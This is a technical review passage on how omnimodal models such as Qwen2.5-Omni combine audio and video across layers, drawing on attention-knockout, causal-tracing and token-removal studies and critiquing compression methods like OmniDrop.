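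Information from video and audio reached the answer by a single path, the same as for silent video. Video and audio tokens exchanged information in the early and middle layers, question tokens took in both kinds of content in the middle layers, and the last position took in information from the question tokens in the late layers. Blocking the last position's attention to video, audio or both barely changed the answer's probability at any depth. The path was the same in the 7B version and in both sizes of Video-SALMONN 2 Plus.

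Within the clip, some connections matter much more than others:

- Attention between frames contributes to nearly every task, even when the answer is about sound.
- Attention between audio chunks hardly matters, probably because the audio encoder has already combined information over time.
- Attention between audio and video matters for recognising speech and for deciding whether a certain person speaks. Most of this effect comes from audio tokens reading video tokens.

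Attention from audio tokens to video tokens matters more than the reverse, possibly because the input order lets only audio tokens attend to the other modality within their own chunk.

How much video and audio each contribute depends on the task, but not always in the way the task's name suggests. Speech recognition and speaker detection draw on both. Questions about who speaks most quietly draw mainly on video, because the options describe people by their hair or glasses and the model has to find those people first. On visual questions from Video-MME, almost the entire effect comes from video.

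Blocking a single connection can have a modest effect. On speech recognition, blocking the question's attention to video reduced the probability of the answer by about 10 per cent, for example from 0.60 to 0.54. With video at one frame per second instead of two, the reduction was only 4.2 per cent. Blocking audio and video together had a large effect in the middle layers on every task, which suggests that each partly replaces the other when only one is blocked.

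The question tokens have different roles. The letter of the correct option collects most of the content, either directly from the clip or through the rest of the question, and the last position gets it from that letter. For the questions about loudness, pitch and speed of speech, the letter collects the content only directly from the clip. An attention map averaged over the whole question therefore mixes a few tokens that collect the evidence with many that don't.

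### Several clips in one prompt

The path changes when a prompt contains several separate images and sounds. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested this with AV-Odyssey, a benchmark in which the model matches one reference item to four candidates in the other modality. In the most common layout, the four candidates come first, followed by the question, the reference and the answer options. For example, the model may receive four pictures of instruments, a question asking which one fits a sound, and then the sound.

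Here information reaches the last position by two parallel routes. In the first, the reference tokens take in information from the candidates and the question in the middle layers, and the last position attends to the reference tokens. In the second, the options take in information directly from the candidates, and the last position attends to the options. The correct option draws mainly on the correct candidate. Blocking attention from the last position to the incorrect options made the correct answer more likely, so the options compete until late in the model.

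The question tokens come after the candidates and could attend to them, but they hardly do, probably because the sound to be matched comes later and the question alone doesn't determine what to look for. The tokens that gather evidence are thus the first ones with access to both the material and the full task. These are the question and its options in an ordinary video prompt, but the reference and the options in this layout, so an attention map made from the question tokens here would miss the selection altogether.

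### When sound and picture disagree

In April 2026, Selvakumar and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Omni-3B often fails to use a video's audio when it writes captions. A separate language model scored how well each caption described the sound. The score was 60 per cent for videos with their original soundtrack and 23 per cent for those with another video's soundtrack. In one mismatched video, a helicopter flies over a city while the soundtrack contains a crying baby and a child speaking. The model described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct".

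The model still represented the sound internally. Selvakumar and colleagues applied a technique called the logit lens to the vectors at the audio positions. It passes each vector through the model's output layer to find the word the vector most resembles. In the last five layers, these words often named the source of the sound, sometimes in Chinese. They scored 61.4 per cent for coverage of the true sounds.

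This score isn't directly comparable with the 23 per cent for captions, because it measures how many of the real sounds appear anywhere in a long list of words. The list can include the siren along with many wrong guesses, while a caption can name only a few sounds. Even so, the list often contained sounds that the caption left out.

Knockout experiments then showed that video interferes with the model's use of sound. The researchers asked the model to describe what it heard and blocked the generated words from attending to either audio or video in windows of nine layers. With matched sound, blocking either one reduced the score by only about 10 per cent, because each could make up for the other. With mismatched sound, blocking audio in the final layers reduced the score by up to half, while blocking video there raised it by about half, to a level Selvakumar and colleagues describe as close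 to that for matched sound. Raising the general caption's score of 23 per cent by half would give only about 35 per cent, so if their description is right, the score for this prompt must have started higher.

They trace the preference for the picture to training. For each word about sound that Qwen2.5-Omni wrote, they checked how Qwen2.5-VL, its counterpart that takes no audio, ranked that word given the same video. Qwen2.5-VL ranked the word first 66.06 per cent of the time and in the top three 85.36 per cent. These figures combine matched and mismatched videos. In a matched video, the picture is often enough to predict the sound, so a high ranking does not prove that Qwen2.5-Omni ignored the audio.

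### Why attention to audio may not reach the output

An audio token usually receives more attention from the text than a video token does, yet video often influences the model's output more. Attention and influence differ in several ways that could explain this.

In the captioning experiment, nearly all the attention to audio came in the first six layers, but the knockouts had their largest effects in the final layers. Heavy attention in the first layers may therefore contribute little to the caption. Much of the attention to audio also does not depend on the question, and a model can attend to speech in general without selecting the sound that the user asked about.

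Information from the audio may also reach the output but have less influence than information from the video. Suppose the audio gives "siren" a score of 2 and the video gives "engine" a score of 4. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, so the model writes "engine". If researchers block the video, the model writes "siren", although the audio is unchanged. The recovery that Selvakumar and colleagues observed fits this explanation better than a failure to extract information from the audio. An attention map can't show this competition because it doesn't record which words each contribution supports.

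### Middle layers or final layers

Selvakumar and colleagues find that audio and video reach the output in the deepest layers, while Suharitdamrong and colleagues find that they do so in the middle layers and only through the question. Both used Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the apparent late integration in captioning may reflect attention sinks, but they also suggest that the two tasks may use different routes.

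Attention sinks could explain a peak in attention, and blocking them could damage a caption by disturbing the model, but they don't easily explain why blocking video improves the description of sound. The difference in task seems more likely to matter. A multiple-choice prompt contains phrases such as "the man in the blue shirt", where the model can collect evidence before it answers. A caption prompt asks only for a description, so the model may have to draw on the clip again for each new word. Window width explains a smaller part of the difference in results. A nine-layer window centred on layer 31 begins at layer 27, so an effect in the "final layers" may start earlier than it seems.

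### Causal tracing in audio models

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, used a different intervention to study models that take only sound and text. They ran each model once with a recording and once with silence of the same length. In a third run, also with silence, they replaced the vectors of the text tokens at one layer with those from the first run. The recovery rate is

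$$\text{RR} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{silent}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{silent}}},$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. If it is 0.9 with the recording, 0.3 with silence and 0.75 after the replacement, the recovery rate is 0.75. Because all later layers have only silence to read, a high rate means that the text tokens already contained most of the information they needed.

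The questions asked for an animal, an emotion, or a speaker's gender or language. In the two DeSTA models, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15. In Voxtral, it peaked early. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero through the early layers and rose abruptly between about layers 18 and 31. The depth at which audio information reaches the text varies widely between models. A shared developer does not reliably predict this depth, since Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio differ from Qwen2.5-Omni in architecture and training.

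Chen and colleagues also replaced the vector at one text position at a time. The last position gave the highest recovery in every model, and they conclude that the model retrieves the audio information there. But much of this result follows from the method. The model predicts the answer from the vector at the last position, so replacing that vector after the final layer completely restores the original answer, whatever route the information took. The smaller peak at the answer options in the middle layers is more informative, and resembles how video and audio-visual models collect evidence at the options.

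### When the clip becomes dispensable

Removing every video and audio token at a given layer is a simpler way to test whether the information needed for the answer has already reached the text tokens. Xin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Adaptive Token Selection for Efficient Omni-Modal LLMs*, did this on WorldSense with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen3-Omni-30B and OmniVinci-9B, another open omnimodal model. Performance collapsed when they removed the tokens in the first half of the layers, but recovered quickly as they moved the removal later. After about 80 per cent of the depth, removal had almost no effect. That point is around layer 22 of 28 in the two smaller models and layer 38 of 48 in the largest.

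Removing the tokens at layer 10 leaves layers 0 to 9 untouched, so the collapse shows that the model still had to move information from the clip to the text after layer 10. Most of this transfer must therefore take place where performance recovers, between about 50 and 80 per cent of the depth. Xin and colleagues instead interpret the collapse as a sign that the early layers combine the clip with the text. Those layers may at least prepare the clip's tokens for the later transfer, as the exchange between frames suggests.

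Suharitdamrong and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They discarded all video and audio tokens after layer 26, and all the question text except the answer options after layer 29. On 1,047 WorldSense questions about videos shorter than a minute, accuracy rose from 45.75 to 46.23 per cent. That is a gain of five correct answers, which could easily be due to chance.

| Models | Intervention | Little effect after |
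|---|---|---|
| Four video models of about 7B | block text-to-video attention in all later layers | 60% of depth |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, trained on video | block all but the selected routes | 63% (video to question) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | discard all video and audio tokens | 75% or earlier |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, OmniVinci-9B, Qwen3-Omni-30B | remove all video and audio tokens | 80% |

The percentages are approximate boundaries. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, discarding the tokens somewhat before layer 26 might have worked equally well. The order of the rows may also reflect the benchmarks or how much loss each group considered small. All four tests still place the end of the transfer well before the last layer.

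### The sharpest maps may come too late

In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, Liang and colleagues found that temporal attention begins to narrow sharply at layer 31, 86 per cent of the way through the model, and is highly concentrated by the last layer. In the models that Xin and colleagues tested, the video and audio tokens were already dispensable at that depth. The clearest attention maps may therefore come from layers after the model has extracted the evidence from these tokens.

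This comparison is an inference across different models, and the same relative depth may not correspond to the same stage of processing in each. The experiments of Suharitdamrong and colleagues make it more convincing because they used the 3B model itself. The model answered equally well without any video or audio tokens after layer 26, and when no text token could attend to them from layer 31 on. So it doesn't need the attention that produces its sharpest maps, at least for multiple-choice questions.

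An attention map from a late layer can still peak at the right moment in the clip. By layer 31, the text tokens' vectors contain content from the clip, so their query vectors may match the frames that content came from. The peak would then be a by-product of a selection made in earlier layers. But it could also come from an attention sink or from a scene that resembles the answer. Knockout can't be used to distinguish these cases, because blocking attention to the peak doesn't change the model's answer.

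Question-token maps from the middle layers are more likely to show the evidence the model uses, even though they look flatter. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the share of attention on labelled frames in Qwen3.5-2B was largest at layer 11 of 24. For captions, it is more useful to examine the late layers, because blocking attention from the generated words to the clip in those layers changes what the model writes.

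## What removing tokens shows about their importance

If a score measures how much a model needs each token, then removing the lowest-scoring tokens should reduce accuracy less than removing others. Developers of compression methods routinely run this test because they want to keep as few tokens as possible. Their results are also evidence about attention maps, unless something else, such as the layer where the tokens are removed, explains them equally well.

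### How OmniDrop removes tokens

Park and colleagues first shorten the input without using the question. They keep the audio tokens that receive the most attention in the audio encoder and merge similar video tokens in neighbouring frames. This leaves 45 per cent of all tokens, or about 150 per chunk.

From then on, the method scores the remaining tokens at almost every layer by the average attention they receive from the text, and removes those with the lowest scores. The share $p_l$ that it removes at layer $l$ of $L$ follows an S-shaped curve:

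$$p_l = p_{\text{init}} + \frac{p_{\text{final}} - p_{\text{init}}}{1 + \exp\!\left(-20\left(\frac{l}{L-2} - 0.5\right)\right)} .$$

For a retention ratio of 30 per cent in the 7B model, $p_{\text{init}}$ is 0 and $p_{\text{final}}$ is 0.2. Each layer $l$ removes a share $p_l$ of the tokens that enter it, so $r_{l+1} = r_l\,(1 - p_l)$, where $r_l$ is the share of the original tokens that enters layer $l$.

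| Layer | Removed at this layer | Left, as a share of tokens entering the decoder | Left, as a share of all original tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.2% | 99.6% | 45% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 97% | 43% |
| 13 | 10% | 79% | 35% |
| 16 | 18% | 46% | 21% |
| 20 | 20% | 19% | 9% |
| 26 | 20% | 5% | 2% |

The 30 per cent retention ratio is a target for the average over all layers, and the schedule's actual average is 29 per cent. A one-minute clip enters the decoder with about 4,500 tokens, of which 3,530 remain after layer 13, 870 after layer 20 and 230 at the last layer. For a retention ratio of 20 per cent, $p_l$ rises from 0.02 to 0.5, and about 25 of the 4,500 tokens remain after layer 20.

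From layer 14 on, the method also favours keeping tokens far from the peak of attention, to preserve some context from the rest of the clip. To remove $k$ tokens, it takes the $2k$ with the lowest scores and adds $0.2\,D$ to each score, where $D$ is the token's distance from the chunk with the highest-scoring token, as a share of the clip's length. It then removes the $k$ tokens with the lowest totals.

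If the scores are raw attention weights, as the formula implies, the bonus is far larger than the scores. With 3,500 tokens left, the average score is at most 0.0003, while each chunk of distance from the peak adds 0.007 in a 30-chunk clip. If the peak is in chunk 5, a token in chunk 6 with a score of 0.0002 totals 0.007, and a token in chunk 25 with a score of 0.00001 totals 0.138. The method removes the first token, although it receives 20 times as much attention as the second.

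The method therefore uses attention to select candidates for removal and distance to choose which half of them to remove. The distance bonus hardly affects accuracy, adding 0.07 points on WorldSense and 0.17 on AVUT at 30 per cent retention, and 0.25 and 0.35 points at 20 per cent. The exact order of the low-scoring tokens seems to matter little.

### Removing tokens inside the decoder or before it

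The table gives accuracy for the 7B model. The versions without selection inside the decoder keep the same tokens through all layers.

| Version | Retention ratio | Video-MME | WorldSense | AVUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100% | 64.67 | 46.85 | 65.17 |
| Removal before the decoder only | 45% | – | 46.50 | 64.19 |
| Removal before the decoder only | 30% | – | 44.33 | 59.34 |
| OmniDrop | 30% | 66.52 | 46.60 | 64.01 |
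| OmniDrop | 20% | 66.44 | 46.50 | 63.67 |

At 30 per cent retention, OmniDrop, which removes tokens inside the decoder, scores 2.3 points higher on WorldSense and 4.7 higher on AVUT than the version that keeps 30 per cent throughout. But OmniDrop gives the first layers 45 per cent of the tokens, and it is almost exactly as accurate as the version that keeps 45 per cent throughout. The tokens it removes in the later layers therefore hardly affect accuracy.

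This would be strong evidence for the attention score if removing other tokens at the same layers did more damage, but Park and colleagues report no random removal inside the decoder. In the same 7B model, Xin and colleagues could delete the entire clip at around layer 22 with almost no loss, so the ranking can't matter much beyond that point. Before layer 11, OmniDrop removes only 3 per cent of the tokens that enter the decoder. Its results at 30 per cent therefore test the scores mainly between layers 11 and 21.

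In another ablation, on the 3B model, Park and colleagues kept the schedule and changed only the source of the scores. They used attention from audio tokens to video tokens instead of attention from text.

| Retention ratio | Source of the scores | WorldSense | AVUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | text | 46.78 | 61.53 |
| 30% | audio | 45.59 | 60.84 |
| 20% | text | 46.19 | 60.55 |
| 20% | audio | 43.25 | 56.57 |

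The difference of 4.0 points on AVUT at 20 per cent shows that the choice of tokens matters, but it doesn't show that the question is the cause, because the causal mask puts the audio scores at a disadvantage. All the audio in a clip can attend to the video of the first chunk, but only the last chunk's audio can attend to the video of the last chunk. If the audio of each chunk spread its attention evenly over the video it can attend to, the first of 30 chunks would receive about 120 times as much attention as the last. Averaging attention over all the audio tokens would therefore remove late video first, whatever it showed. Dividing each video token's score by the number of audio tokens that can attend to it would make the comparison fairer.

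### Choosing whole frames before the decoder

OmniDrop keeps the tokens that the text attends to, wherever they occur in the clip. A simpler approach is to find the important moments first and keep all their tokens. Liang and colleagues tested this on DailyOmni with the 3B model, keeping 35 per cent of all tokens, including all the audio. That leaves room for about 28 per cent of the video tokens, or eight or nine of the 30 pairs of frames in a 30-second clip.

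| Video tokens kept | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5 | |
| The same number from every pair, chosen by encoder attention | 61.7 | −0.8 |
| Whole pairs that differ most from the previous pair | 58.7 | −3.8 |
| The same rule, with features from a separate image model | 58.6 | −3.9 |
| Whole pairs where the encoder's attention map changes most (two measures) | 57.8 and 56.9 | −4.7 and −5.6 |
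| Whole pairs with the most attention at decoder layer 0 | 55.6 | −6.9 |

None of these rules for choosing whole pairs can take the full question into account. The first four measure only the video, and the last uses attention at layer 0, before the model can combine the question's words. A rule based on change gives a high score to a cut to a new scene, even if the question is about a quiet moment ten seconds later. The results are good evidence against choosing only a few moments at this stage, but they do not show that the evidence for an answer is spread over the whole clip.

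A further experiment suggests that the gaps cause most of the loss. Liang and colleagues gave favoured frames more tokens without removing every token from the others. In one version, the favoured fifth of the pairs kept about three quarters of their video tokens and the rest kept about a sixth. Accuracy was 61.5 per cent, nearly the same as when tokens were spread evenly. Keeping a few tokens from each of the less favoured pairs apparently avoids most of the loss. Keeping whole pairs at regular intervals would be a useful control, since it would leave gaps without relying on any measure of importance.

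The even spread works less well on longer videos, lowering scores by 3.0 points on Video-MME and 2.2 on LVOmniBench, compared with 0.8 on DailyOmni. Slightly favouring some frames gives about the same results as the even spread on all five benchmarks.

### A second selection at the middle layer

Liang and colleagues then added a second selection at the decoder's middle layer, where attention from the question determines which video tokens to keep. To average 35 per cent of the tokens across all layers, they kept 50 per cent in the first half of the layers and 20 per cent in the second half. Accuracy on DailyOmni was 62.9 per cent, compared with 62.0 per cent when 35 per cent of the tokens stayed in every layer. At an average of 15 per cent, the second selection raised accuracy more, from 57.2 to 59.1 per cent.

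They attribute the gain to attention that reflects the task. But the version with two selections also has more tokens in the first half of the decoder, where they matter most. When the attention scores came instead from audio and video tokens, which cannot attend to the question, accuracy at 35 per cent was still 62.7. So on this benchmark, 0.7 of the 0.9 points remain without any guidance from the question.

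The question seems to matter more in conversations. On LongShOT, a benchmark of multi-turn dialogues about long videos, at 35 per cent retention the 30B model scored 28.2 with question guidance and 27.8 with audio and video guidance. At 15 per cent, the scores were 22.6 and 21.8. In these tests, the second selection removed audio, which makes up 78 per cent of the input.

This second selection chooses single tokens, so it can take many from one moment and none from another. We don't yet know whether it could safely choose whole chunks, because all the experiments with whole frames selected them before the decoder. Xin and colleagues come closer to testing this. Between 50 and 80 per cent of the model's depth, they give each time window a token budget according to the attention it receives from the last text token. Without this step, the average over six benchmarks falls from 51.4 to 51.0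 per cent. Ranking the tokens of all windows together gives 50.9 per cent.

These budgets may be nearly equal in practice, because the formula applies a softmax to average attention weights. Unless the program rescales them first, weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 would give budgets that differ by less than 0.1 per cent. Guo and colleagues also even out their selection over time by dividing the video into eight stretches and favouring those with few selected tokens so far. The bonus for a stretch with none is 0.45, while the average video token scores about 0.001. Adding this bonus raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 56.54 to 56.85 per cent.

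Broad coverage does no harm in any of these methods, even when attention from the question has already shaped the choice. This may be because the average attention map in the middle layers is still flat over time. The few heads that Du and colleagues selected give a sharper signal, and cropping a video to the interval these heads mark improved answers. But that method runs the model a second time, and its task is to locate a single event.

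### Which layers give useful scores

The methods read their scores at very different depths. The table compares one setting of each.

| | Guo and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7B | 3B | 7B |
| Stated retention ratio | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Layers of selection | 3 (audio), 5 (video) | 18 | mainly 11 to 26 |
| Depth | 11% and 18% | 50% | from 39% |
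| Share of tokens in the first layers | 100% | 50% | 45% |
| Share of tokens in the last layer | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| Average over layers | 38% | 35% | 29% |
| Alternatives tested | layers 1 to 5 | layers 9 and 27 | a different schedule |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group tested. Guo and colleagues compared only the first five layers of the 7B model, so their results don't show whether layer 14 would have been better. For video, the best results were at layers 4 and 5, the upper end of this range, and accuracy might have kept rising at later layers.

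The choice of layer can affect accuracy even within this narrow range. Reading both scores at a single layer reduced accuracy on AVUT from 63.67 to 57.47 per cent but left accuracy on WorldSense unchanged at 44.80 per cent. For audio, the choice among the first five layers made little difference on most benchmarks.

Liang and colleagues tested token selection at three layers. The model averaged 53.4 per cent over five benchmarks with selection at layer 18, compared with 52.2 at layer 9 and 52.9 at layer 27. To keep an average of 35 per cent of the tokens across all layers, they had to change how many the model kept before and after each cut. With the cut at layer 9, 64 per cent of the tokens enter the decoder and 25 per cent remain afterwards. With the cut at layer 27, 41 per cent enter and 16 per cent remain. The small differences in benchmark results therefore reflect the number of tokens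 kept as well as the quality of the scores used to select them.

Park and colleagues provide little evidence for any particular layer. Their S-shaped schedule performed as well as an exponential one at 30 per cent retention and about 0.3 points better at 20 per cent.

The methods also differ in ways that their stated retention ratios don't show. For Guo and colleagues, 25 per cent is the share of tokens left after the last cut. All the video tokens are present up to layer 5, so the average over layers is about 38 per cent. Their method also ends with about ten times as many tokens at the last layer as OmniDrop, so it can tolerate more mistakes in a shallow score.

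Shallow attention scores remain unreliable even when tokens are ranked within each modality. FastV is an older method that ranks tokens by attention at a shallow layer, and Xin and colleagues tested a version that ranks audio and video tokens separately. When the 7B model kept 35 per cent of tokens, this version averaged 49.3 per cent over six benchmarks, below the 49.9 per cent for random removal. When the model kept 15 per cent, the gap grew to 3.3 points.

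Guo and colleagues obtain better results from shallow layers, but their method also fixes the share of audio and uses only the last four question tokens. When they replaced a shared ranking with separate budgets, rankings and layers, accuracy rose from 54.81 to 56.54 per cent. Since they changed all three together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

The comparison across layers needs the same budget and ranking rule at every layer, with random removal at each layer as a baseline. Without that baseline, late layers would always look best. At layer 24 of the 7B model, for example, removing tokens according to even a meaningless score should cause almost no loss.

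### Random removal as a baseline

With 35 per cent of tokens left in the 3B model, random removal reduces accuracy on DailyOmni from 62.5 to 56.8 per cent, whereas the full method of Liang and colleagues reaches 62.9. On WorldSense, the model scores 46.4 with all tokens, 45.8 with their method and 42.8 with random removal. The choice of tokens therefore matters, but removing almost two thirds of them at random lowers accuracy on WorldSense by only 3.6 points.

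The margin over random removal generally grows as fewer tokens remain. Xin and colleagues report these averages over six benchmarks for the 7B model, which scores 51.2 per cent with all tokens.

| Retention ratio | Random removal | Most varied tokens, without the question | Full method, with question attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 49.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| 25% | 48.6 | 50.0 | 50.9 |
| 15% | 47.0 | 48.3 | 49.5 |
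| 10% | 45.0 | 47.3 | 48.6 |

The method in the middle column keeps tokens that differ as much as possible from one another. It comes within 1.3 points of the full method at every ratio, although it never uses the question. Part of the gap may arise because the full method keeps more tokens in the early layers.

Even the random baseline's score depends on the set-up. For the 7B model on DailyOmni at 35 per cent retention, Liang and colleagues report 56.7 per cent for random removal and 61.8 per cent for FastV, which selects tokens by their attention in a shallow layer. Xin and colleagues report 59.7 and 59.6 per cent, so shallow attention looks much better than chance only in the first study. The full model scores about 64 per cent in both. The balance between modalities may partly explain the difference, because Xin and colleagues kept 65 per cent of the audio and 30 per cent of the video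 in their random baseline. A fair baseline should keep the same share of each modality as the method under test, at the same layers.

Small differences between methods may also be due to chance. Suppose exactly one of two methods is right on 15 per cent of the questions. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about 0.7 points on WorldSense, which has 3,172 questions, and 1.1 points on DailyOmni, which has 1,197. The 6.1-point gap between random removal and the full method on DailyOmni is far too large to be explained by chance, but the 0.8-point gap for the even spread and the 0.2-point gap for question guidance could easily be due to it.

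### When accuracy rises after removal

Removing tokens sometimes makes a model more accurate. OmniDrop's gain of 1.85 points on Video-MME corresponds to about 50 of the benchmark's 2,700 questions. At the same retention ratio, OmniZip and DASH, which select tokens before the decoder without using the question, also improve on the full model, with 65.85 and 65.67 per cent. OmniDrop's gain therefore doesn't by itself show that its scores identified distracting material and removed it.

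Removing tokens at random can also raise accuracy. On LVOmniBench, Xin and colleagues measured 33.3 per cent accuracy with all tokens and 34.9 per cent after removing 65 per cent of them at random. The gain is 16 answers out of 1,014, which could be luck. If it is real, shortening the input probably helps in itself. Park and colleagues use up to 768 frames per video on Video-MME, which is about 55,000 video tokens at 144 tokens per pair of frames. A model may handle such a long input less well than a shorter one, whichever tokens remain. A gain over using all tokens is therefore weak evidence for an importance score if random removal produces the same gain.

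### What removal can say about a token

A token's importance depends on which other tokens remain. If a man's red jacket appears in 40 tokens, removing any 30 of them may not affect the model's answer to a question about its colour, but removing all 40 would. A low loss after removal therefore shows that the remaining tokens were sufficient, but not that the removed ones were irrelevant. Neighbouring video tokens are often redundant in this way, which is why merging them before the decoder works so well.

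Removing the highest-scoring tokens is a complementary test. If accuracy falls more than after random removal, the score identifies tokens that others can't easily replace. Jung and colleagues saw a modest version of this effect in VideoLLaMA2 when they removed the tokens that received the most attention from the last position.

Neither test shows that importance depends on the question. To test that, researchers could select tokens using the attention from one question, then ask a different question about the same video. If the model answers as well as it does with tokens selected for the second question, the attention score mainly finds tokens that are useful for any question. A large drop in accuracy would be direct evidence that the model needs different parts of the video for different questions. The two questions should concern separate moments, and the retention ratio should be low,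 because most answers stay the same even when a random 35 per cent of tokens are kept.
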